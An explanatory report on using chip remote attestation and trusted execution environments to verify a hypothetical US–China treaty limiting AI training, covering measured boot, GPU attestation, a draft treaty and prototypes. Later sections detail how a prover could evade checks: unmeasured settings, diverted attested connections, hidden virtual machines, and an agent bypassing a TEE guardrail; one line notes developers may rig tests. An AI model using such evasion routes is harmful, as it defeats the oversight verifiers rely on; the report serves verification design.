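# Can chip-level attestation verify AI development treaties?

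## What an AI treaty would need to verify

An AI development treaty would be an agreement between states to limit, or at least report, the building of their most capable AI systems. No such treaty exists, but researchers have begun to study how one could work between countries that do not trust each other. Much of their work concerns verification, which means checking that each side complies. One proposal is to take part of the evidence from computer chips. Through a process called remote attestation, a modern processor can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, and someone on another continent can check the signature. Whether a treaty could rely on this depends first on what the treaty would need to verify.

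Many proposals regulate training, in which computers adjust the billions of numbers inside an AI model, called its weights, until the model performs well on a very large set of examples. Engineers measure the amount of computation, or training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Developers train models on AI chips, processors that carry out many operations in parallel, and house thousands of them in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. The usual chip for comparison is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which cost about $30,000 in 2025. The same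 chips can also run a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, which is called inference.

As a reference case, suppose two rival states sign a treaty that requires each to declare every training run above a fixed number of operations and forbids both from conducting such runs in secret. Both have large AI industries, and each suspects the other would gain a lot by cheating. This case is simpler than any treaty diplomats would sign, since it leaves out what the declared models may do and what happens to a state that breaks the rules, but it includes the main difficulties of verification.

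Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the parties the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier checks it. In the reference case, each state is both. A state is an unusual prover because it can command the companies on its territory and controls the buildings, staff and chips. The verifier may be the rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals, or a standing body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The verifier does not have to observe a violation directly. Baker and colleagues note that if a state refuses to cooperate, the others can presume a violation, and a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach.

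### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues say the verifier must check that the prover described its declared computing accurately and left nothing undeclared. If both are true, every large use of computing complied with the rules.

A state can lie about a declared run, for example by reporting a small language model or a weather simulation when it trained a large model. It can also truthfully declare a run that breaks a rule and hope that nobody notices. This second kind of violation matters little in the reference case, where the only duty is to declare. If a treaty required safety tests or prohibited certain training data, the verifier would also have to examine the model and the data.

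A prover can do undeclared computing inside a data centre the verifier knows about, by using chips at times or in numbers that its declarations omit. It can also do so at a site the verifier doesn't know about, or at many small ones. Even a small gap in the accounts of a known site can matter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s would reach that total in little more than a day if coordinating them caused no delay. A verifier who can account for 28 days out of 30 at a data centre of that size has not ruled out such a run.

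Baker and colleagues aim at a coarser target, the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, which is at least ten times as much computing. They do so partly because methods based on random samples and estimates may fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. The threshold negotiators choose therefore also determines how precise the verification must be.

A prover who means to cheat will look for the route with the least risk of detection, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Excellent evidence about declared runs is of little use if nobody has counted the chips. The prover can also split a violation between unreported hours at known sites and computing at hidden sites, so that neither part looks large. Baker and colleagues would address this by setting a lower threshold for each separate check than for the regime as a whole.

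Their reason for keeping accounts of chips is practical. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that a search for them would have to be far more intrusive.

### What inspectors cannot see, and what states will not show

Software leaves no physical trace that an inspector could find by walking through a data centre. Uranium enrichment, by contrast, requires specialised equipment and sheds particles that a swab can pick up. A training run produces a file that fits on storage one person can carry. An operator can use the same chips for a forbidden run in March and for answering customers' questions in April, and the racks, cables and cooling pipes will look the same in both months. A power meter gives some idea of how hard the chips are working but does not identify the model.

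The verifier also cannot rely on testing the AI products that the other country's companies sell. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may keep a model for its own use. A dishonest developer may also recognise the test and rig the answers. Even an honest test of a product's behaviour reveals little about how its developer trained it.

States have good reason not to let inspectors read everything. A full declaration in the scheme of Baker and colleagues would contain the model's weights, its training code, and the data from its training and use. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues for guarding technical secrets even if Chinese researchers would soon discover most of them, because a lead of a few months could still be an important advantage. Information about who owns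 which chips is less sensitive; the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The verifier also has to keep its test questions secret, because a prover that reads them beforehand can prepare a model to pass.

Trusted execution environments appeal to treaty designers because they seem to let one state check another's AI development without seeing its secrets. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. The industry sells the technology as confidential computing. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded in the TEE, called a measurement, which changes if the software changes. It then signs a report of the measurement with a secret key, which a chain of certificates ties to the chip's maker. Two states could agree on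 a program that, for example, adds up the operations in a training run and releases only the total. The prover would run it on its own secret records, and the verifier would receive the total with a signed report that the agreed program had produced it. Nobody from the other side would see the weights, and one office could collect reports from thousands of chips. Some of the hardware is already on sale. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore among the AI chip designers that have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues also give reasons to expect that attackers can break the present versions, and they treat security features on the chip as one of six layers of verification.

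### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty article by article, with a commentary. The institute is an American nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The draft goes much further than the reference case. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, possibly for decades. Four numbers define most of the treaty's scope.

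| Term in the draft | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | States ban training runs above this level |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | States ban further training of existing models above this level |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Runs above this level need a report, approval and monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

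Within 120 days, each state must give the coalition's technical body a register of its covered chip clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, and wait for approval before the transfer. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and monitoring of new chips starts at the factory. Chips form a cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast network links, or work together on a task, so a state cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings joined by cable.

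Inspectors do much of the checking. A run above the Monitored Threshold needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training site. Before it starts, the state reports all the training code and data and estimates the number of operations, and the inspectors check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The inspectors may not take away storage devices or data, but the technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and at the end. A state would guard copies of a frontier model most closely. The draft makes the demand easier to accept because most permitted runs stay below 10²⁴ operations and would produce models well behind the best. The demand would be harder to accept under a treaty like the reference case, which lets frontier training continue.

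Under this scheme, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and attestation would come later. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that can distinguish training from inference, which would permit more uses of chips with fewer inspections. They consider remote attestation immature and think even a developed version would probably fail if nobody knew where the chips were, because an owner could, for instance, decline to update the firmware. They adopt an estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, that mechanisms able to withstand covert cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. As of November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

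The draft depends on finding the chips first, and it acknowledges that this is uncertain. It describes a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide, and says intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be quite difficult below 100, yet it sets its limit at 16.

Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for three more years, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²², and the 16 unmonitored chips could produce it in four weeks instead of two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into AI methods, a rule its authors would police mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and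 intelligence gathering.

The draft provides for challenge inspections when a violation is suspected, modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Executive Council approves the inspections. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. Taken by itself, that rule would seem to let either country block an inspection of its own sites, which makes the independent intelligence efforts that the draft leaves to each country more important.

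### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China now talk about AI at the highest level, but as of early December 2026 they had announced no limit on training and no arrangement for verifying one. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, and in Lima that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 produced plans for new government talks on AI safety, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks among the summit's most important results. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in long-running unofficial talks described the setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

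On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* in the newsletter amodo.

The governments have made only modest agreements since then. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the two sides to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release.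 It also reports that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on these guardrails shortly after Washington tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

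Researchers from the two countries have explored verification further than their governments have. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and work with the authorities and companies concerned.

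## How a chip proves what software it is running

One machine in the reference case is a server that its owner has declared for inference only. It holds an Intel processor and eight Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip). It is supposed to answer customers' questions with one model that the state has already reported. The verifier, in another country, wants evidence that the server runs the software both states agreed on. Remote attestation supplies that evidence as a set of signed reports, and preparation for them starts in the factory.

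### A secret fused into the chip

A digital signature uses two matching numbers, a private key for signing and a public key for checking the result. A chip that signs reports needs a private key that the machine's operator cannot read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia arranges this in the H100. The researchers pieced together much of the design from patents, driver code and experiments, because Nvidia publishes only high-level descriptions and keeps most of the relevant software closed. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different device identity key into each chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite afterwards. The evidence indicates that only a dedicated security processor inside the GPU can read the key.

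Nvidia issues a certificate for each chip, a signed statement that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU, since a program imitating a GPU could also present a key. Two intermediate certificates connect it to Nvidia's root certificate, which the company signed itself. The checking software keeps its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver on the server could otherwise supply a false one. It also uses an Nvidia online service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

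The H100 signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. When the chip starts, it derives this key from the fused secret and hashes of its firmware (the low-level software that operates the device), then uses the identity key to certify the attestation key. Changing the firmware therefore changes the attestation key.

Every later check relies on these keys. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or the power to certify a new one, could in principle sign valid reports about software that never ran, even without having the chip. Governments may have influence over the companies that hold this power, which matters much more in a treaty than in ordinary commerce.

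### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program in permanent memory runs first and loads the firmware. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the applications. Under secure boot, each stage starts the next only if an approved party has signed it. Under measured boot, each stage computes and records a hash of the next one before starting it, which lets a distant party find out which software started.

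A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length. Any change to the input, even of a single bit, gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen result. The chip keeps the record in a special register and updates it by a fixed rule:

new = H(old ‖ next stage)

The sign ‖ means that the two items are joined end to end. In practice the chip usually joins the hash of the next stage, which is shorter than the stage itself. If the register starts at zero, a machine with four stages goes through these values:

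- m₁ = H(0 ‖ firmware)
- m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ bootloader)
- m₃ = H(m₂ ‖ kernel)
- m₄ = H(m₃ ‖ application)

The final value m₄ depends on all four stages. Suppose the prover swaps the kernel for one that conceals a training program. The bootloader hashes the altered kernel and records the hash in the register before running it, so m₃ and m₄ both change. The altered kernel can then add further entries, but software cannot set the register to a value of its choice. To get back to the expected m₄, the kernel would have to find an entry that hashes to it. With a 384-bit hash, a length Nvidia uses for some components, that would take around 2³⁸⁴ guesses.

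The rule also captures loading order, because H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) differs from H(H(0 ‖ B) ‖ A). Order matters because a logging program can record every request if it starts before the model but may miss some if it starts afterwards, even though the machine has loaded the same files.

All of this depends on the earliest code measuring accurately, because no code runs before it to check it. Chip makers therefore put that code in permanent memory. On some Nvidia systems, a separate controller made by the company Microchip also checks the GPU's first firmware, according to Gu and colleagues.

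### The signed report and its reference values

A genuine report could be out of date. A prover could run the agreed software once, save the report, then install something else and send the saved copy whenever anyone asked. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, at the start of each check. The chip includes the nonce in the report before signing it, so the report must have been made after the request.

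Gu and colleagues found that an H100's report contains data identifying the driver and firmware versions, along with 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares each hash with a reference value, the hash expected from an untampered device, and rejects the GPU if any hash doesn't match. Nvidia publishes the reference values in signed files for each version.

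The two states need a reference value for the application that they both trust. Reviewers can read the application's source code, but the chip hashes the binary, which is the file that a compiler produces from source code and the machine runs. Reading every line of the source therefore doesn't tell a reviewer whether the measured binary came from it.

Reproducible builds solve this problem by fixing every input to the compilation, including the compiler version, libraries and build scripts, so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. In the reference case, each state could compile the agreed source on its own computers and check that both got the same hash. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still uncommon, because builds often pick up small differences from the machine that ran them. Many projects instead use a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, which signs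 a statement that it made the binary from a given source. Rival states might be reluctant to rely on GitHub Actions, because Microsoft owns GitHub.

The states cannot recompute the reference values for Nvidia's closed firmware in this way. They can confirm that a GPU runs the firmware Nvidia released, but they have to rely on Nvidia's account of what that firmware does.

### Keeping the operator out after start-up

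A measurement describes software at the moment it loads. If the operator could alter the program in memory afterwards, the report would be correct about what loaded but useless as evidence of what is running. The processor therefore has to protect the software while it runs, and attestation depends on this protection as much as on the keys.

Cloud companies usually divide a physical server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory. In a TEE, the processor blocks this access, which is called memory isolation. Memory encryption protects data in the separate memory chips outside the processor. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP give each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key, and circuits on the processor encrypt data as it goes out to memory and decrypt it when it returns. The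 hypervisor still decides which memory each machine gets, but it sees only encrypted data and which addresses the machine uses. Researchers have defeated these protections in several products.

Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single application. Developers had to write software specially for it, and its protected memory was too small for most AI work. A confidential virtual machine holds a complete operating system, so existing programs run with little or no change. Its measurement covers the software inside the virtual machine but not the host's hypervisor, which the design already treats as hostile.

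This convenience makes more work for the verifier, who must review an operating system as well as an application. A flaw in the kernel could let someone switch off the agreed controls after start-up. Gloria Z reports that companies selling private AI services try to strip the system down to a kernel, a start-up program and the application. They leave out tools for remote login and for installing software, which an intruder could use to change the machine.

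### Tying the GPU to the host processor

Most AI computing happens on GPUs, but a report from the host processor covers only the virtual machine. A GPU's own report identifies the GPU's firmware but not the program that sends it work. Nvidia's first commercial version of confidential computing, on the H100, therefore works only with a host processor that has its own TEE. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software across a cluster of machines, treats the host processor as the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report.

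When the H100 starts in confidential mode, the driver inside the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, of which Gu and colleagues counted 44. The PCIe link between the host processor and the GPU lies outside the protected area, so the sender encrypts or signs data in its own memory and leaves it in an ordinary buffer, where the receiver collects and checks it. A firewall on the GPU also blocks the host's usual access. To test it, Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million control addresses from the host. In normal mode 7.94% of them returned a value, but in confidential mode only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. The researchers asked Nvidia what those 1,042 addresses are for.

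Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, uses the order of events to link the two reports. A small program starts first inside the virtual machine, requests reports from the attached GPUs, checks them and adds the outcome to the report that the host processor signs. The processor has already measured this program, so a verifier who knows the program's source code knows that it would have rejected a GPU that failed the checks.

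The H100 has limits for large models. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not encrypt its own memory, which sits inside the chip package, or the fast NVLink connections between GPUs. Nvidia later added a mode that places eight GPUs and four switches in one confidential virtual machine, but NVLink remained unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and NVLink. In February 2026, Blackwell still passed data to the host through the ordinary buffer, although Linux had begun to support a more direct encrypted link.

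The newest generation in 2026 is Rubin. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes its main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the connections between them. Nvidia also designs the host processors, so a verifier would depend on Nvidia alone, whereas earlier systems involved both Nvidia and Intel. The verifier would have fewer certificates to check, but would lose any chance that one company would notice if the other were dishonest.

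More components also give an operator more ways to pass off the wrong one as genuine. The operator might replace a component after it has passed its check, or relay the verifier's request to a genuine component elsewhere and present the answer as local. In the abstract of a June talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that one challenge they had met was binding separate components together to prevent such attacks. They also mentioned inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards.

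### What the protection costs

Confidential mode now slows inference only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with the mode on and off, on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. Poorly suited software or settings raised the loss to between 30 and 40%, mostly because each command to the GPU takes longer in confidential mode and some programs send many small ones. Calculation on the GPU itself did not slow down.

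Confidential mode reduced training output by 10 to 13%, entirely because it encrypts the traffic between GPUs. A state that agreed to train only in this mode would get roughly a tenth less training from the same chips. The loss could be different for a frontier training run, which connects thousands of GPUs across many servers, because Asad and Grunseid measured only one server. They also found that confidential mode disables detailed profiling of the GPU's work to keep secrets from leaking through the profiler. A treaty program that counts operations would therefore probably have to calculate the number from the model's size and the amount of data.

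*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some verification tools may need only new firmware or drivers, because they can build on the secure boot and trusted execution environments (TEEs) that chips already have. That would be a large advantage over mechanisms that require new chips.

### The declared server, check by check

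The verifier can now send a nonce to the inference server and receive a report from the Intel processor, a report from each of the eight GPUs, and their certificates. The agreed program has also hashed the model's weights while loading them and passed that hash to the processor to include in its report. The verifier then makes the following checks.

| Check | What a pass shows | Whom the verifier must trust |
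|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates on the processor's report | A genuine Intel processor signed it | Intel |
| Measurement of the virtual machine | The agreed software started | Intel's circuits, and the verifier's own review and compilation of the source |
| Hash of the weights | The program loaded the declared model | The same, since the agreed program computes the hash |
| Signatures, certificates and revocation status for the GPUs | Eight genuine Nvidia GPUs signed, and Nvidia has not revoked their certificates | Nvidia |
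| Hashes of GPU firmware and driver | The GPUs run versions that Nvidia released | Nvidia, for the software and for the reference values |
| Nonce in every report | The reports are newer than the request | Intel and Nvidia, whose chips insert it |

The verifier and the prover must also trust the companies that manufacture the chips, because neither can look inside a finished processor and confirm that it matches the design.

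Commercial services already combine most of these checks. Intel (2026) offers one that verifies the processor's report itself, forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia, and returns a single signed result for up to eight GPUs. Intel's sample result gives an overall pass or fail, followed by an entry for each GPU with the nonce, the chip model, the driver version and a number that identifies the individual device. Each entry also records that secure boot was on, debugging was off and the measurements matched. A treaty verifier could look up the device number in a register of declared chips like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

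A state would probably want to examine the original reports itself rather than accept a summary signed by two foreign companies. Even then it would need Nvidia, because Intel's local version of the GPU checks still fetches the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia's services. The standard version issues no result when it cannot reach Nvidia. A treaty would need a rule for such outages to keep network failures and violations from being mistaken for each other.

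If every check passes and the hardware works as its makers describe, the verifier knows that this server started the agreed software with the declared model on genuine chips, but does not know what other machines are doing.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that a University of Cambridge team built for safety tests. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, and users want to know that the model they talk to is the one that was tested. The team used a TEE as an environment all three could trust.

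The audit starts with an empty TEE running published software. The TEE creates a new pair of encryption keys and issues an attestation containing its measurement and the public key. The developer and the auditor each check the measurement against the published software. The developer encrypts the weights with the public key and the auditor encrypts the test with it, so only the software inside the TEE can read either. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the TEE. Finally, it publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation linking it to hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.

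Later, another TEE serves the model to users. It hashes the weights it receives and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer could take this record to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something.

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, a cloud TEE from Amazon Web Services (AWS). This TEE had no GPU, so the team used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic language. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

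| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores, same hourly price as the TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The scores inside and outside the TEE are close, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to random sampling of the model's answers. The TEE itself made the model about 10% slower. It also needed a larger rented machine, which made the model 2.2 times as expensive to run. Most of the overhead came from running without a GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU. By the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times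 is for an ordinary processor without the TEE. Results on Blackwell a year later suggest that confidential GPUs should remove most of this overhead.

The design suits parties who have conflicting interests but can all trust AWS. AWS designs the hardware, signs the attestations and keeps the machine in its own building, so neither the developer nor the auditor can physically tamper with it. In the reference case, the prover would own the building and could take the machine apart.

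Schnabl and colleagues also propose running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can later rely on the attestation it trusts. Two states could use one American and one Chinese chip. This would make cheating harder, because a forged result from one chip would have to match the result from the other. But the secrets would be less safe, because both chips would hold the weights and the test questions, and an attacker would need to break only one.

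## What a genuine attestation leaves unproved

A country could break a treaty that limits its use of chips nationwide even while the declared inference server produces valid reports. This would be true even if the hardware worked exactly as its makers describe, nobody had tampered with it, and Intel and Nvidia were honest.

### Agreed software that fails to enforce the rule

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program works as intended. Besides flaws in the kernel, Gloria Z lists application bugs and operator mistakes as ordinary reasons it might not.

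A program that adds up training operations could get the total wrong through a simple error. Engineers often estimate training compute at six operations per weight for each token of training text. By that rule, training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is under a limit of 10²⁴. If the prover runs the same text through the model twice, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ and the run breaks the limit. A program that read the size of the data set but did not count the passes would report 6 × 10²³ in both cases, and the chip would sign that figure.

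Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, measured this gap in a working system. A guardrail is a filter that checks what an AI agent receives, does or answers, and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. The researchers ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, with a guardrail inside an AWS TEE, which attested with each answer that the guardrail had run. They then altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer in 210 trials, and verification caught every change. But on a public set of toxic and harmless chat messages, the guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

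The guardrail design has another weakness that a treaty program would probably share. Users can compute the expected hash only if the guardrail's code is public, so a dishonest developer can study the code and look for inputs that get past the guardrail. A state could do the same with a treaty program, since both sides would have read the source before agreeing to it.

The other weakness comes from secrecy. The measurement doesn't cover the developer's agent, because the agent is private and the TEE loads it afterward. An agent that could run its own commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions, which cannot execute anything. That would be hard to apply to training, where the part a state wants to hide may itself be a program. Gloria Z leaves open how much an owner can hide without undermining the review.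 If the weights and the users' questions are only numbers that a known program multiplies, hiding them does little to weaken the review. But real inference software is complicated, and reviewers may be unable to judge it if they see only part of it.

### Settings outside the measurement

A correct program can still misbehave if the operator controls its settings. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system WhatsApp uses to process messages with AI inside TEEs. According to Gloria Z, the audit heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. The measurement has to include feature flags, which switch parts of a program on or off, and the values and options a program receives when it starts (environment variables and invocation arguments). If it leaves out a setting that matters, an operator can change the program's behaviour without changing the hash.

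On the declared server, for example, an option might set where the program writes its request log. If the measurement omitted that option, the verifier would get the expected hash whether the log went to the agreed store or nowhere. Gloria Z considers such omissions perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because the adversary need not break any cryptography.

The remedy is to include the settings in the measurement. Tinfoil ties its configuration file to the command that starts the virtual machine, and a small program that runs first enforces the file's requirements. This works if the reviewers have thought of every setting that matters. They also need to confirm that the agreed program runs, since a program's file can be on a machine and included in its measurement without ever being run.

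Hashes of model weights can have similar gaps. The same twelve numbers, in the same order, can fill a table of three rows and four columns or one of four rows and three columns, and the two tables would compute different things. If the hash covers only the sequence of numbers, perhaps because the developer wants to hide the model's structure, both tables give the same hash. Operators also often compress the weights while loading them, and a hash taken before then does not cover the version the machine uses. The states would have to agree exactly what to hash, in what order and when.

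### Connections that end at another machine

The verifier needs a fresh report and must also know that its encrypted connection ends at the chip that signed the report, especially if it is about to send secret test questions. Web browsers set up encrypted connections with a protocol called TLS. Attested TLS adds the chip's report to that setup, so that the verifier can check the software at the other end before sending anything.

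In 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that this combination can fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The client checks the genuine server but then encrypts its data for the compromised machine. The team tested seven methods of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The protocol mainly checks which software is running and does too little to establish which machine is running it.

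The problem affects products in use, including WhatsApp's private processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. One of the resulting vulnerabilities received a high severity rating. SEAT, a working group on attested connections at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is building formal verification into its standards. Formal verification means mathematically proving that a protocol has its intended properties. Such proofs could show whether a new design resists diversion.

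In commerce, an attacker would first need some control over the network between a customer and a cloud company. In the reference case, the prover already has that control because it owns the server, the building and the cables. If it diverted the verifier's connection to a machine it could read, it would learn the verifier's test questions.

### Other work on the same chips

An attestation from a confidential virtual machine covers only that machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second one on the same hardware, with a different model or without the agreed monitoring. The first machine could not detect the second, because TEEs are designed to keep virtual machines from observing each other. The verifier could therefore receive valid reports that seem to account for every GPU in the building while part of the capacity runs other workloads.

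To estimate how much this could matter, Gloria Z takes a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assumes that 1% of this capacity is unaccounted for. Together the GPUs do 10¹⁹ operations per second, so that 1% does 10¹⁷. At that rate, reaching the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a very rough estimate.

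The general formula is

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × hidden share)

Ten times as many chips cut the time to a tenth, and a threshold ten times as high makes it ten times as long. With the hidden share fixed at 1%, the formula gives these times:

| Declared chips | 10²² operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
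| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The bottom row could represent all the declared chips of a large country. If a verifier accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 1% could still, in theory, complete a forbidden run every 28 hours.

Negotiators could also start by choosing how much computation a site must be unable to hide, such as 10²⁴ operations within a year. At a site with 10,000 chips, the verifier would then have to account for about 99.7% of the capacity. With 100,000 chips the figure is 99.97%, which leaves less than three hours of the whole site's time per year unaccounted for. Data centres normally lose more time than that to repairs, restarts and waiting for data, so the verifier would need evidence that idle chips were really idle.

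The calculation treats all hidden capacity as equally useful, but in practice it isn't. One percent of the capacity of 10,000 chips could mean 100 chips working on the secret run all the time, or all 10,000 working on it for about 14 minutes a day. The 100 chips would be easier to use, but they would be missing from the declared work all year, and a verifier might notice. Using all 10,000 would leave every chip on its declared job for most of the day, but the operator would have to stop that work daily, load the secret model, and save it again. Training on small amounts of spare capacity across thousands of busy GPUs would be slower still, because the GPUs would have to keep exchanging results. The times in the table are therefore closer to a prover's best case than to a forecast.

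A prover could also hide capacity by overstating how long its declared jobs took. If it claims 100 hours for a job that took 90, it has ten hours left for undeclared work. Gloria Z suggests that an auditor could repeat randomly chosen jobs, perhaps inside a TEE to keep the data private, and compare the resources they need with the claim. Another possible check is to have a GPU run a quick calculation with the declared weights, without warning. If another model had replaced those weights in memory, the GPU would have to reload them and would respond too late.

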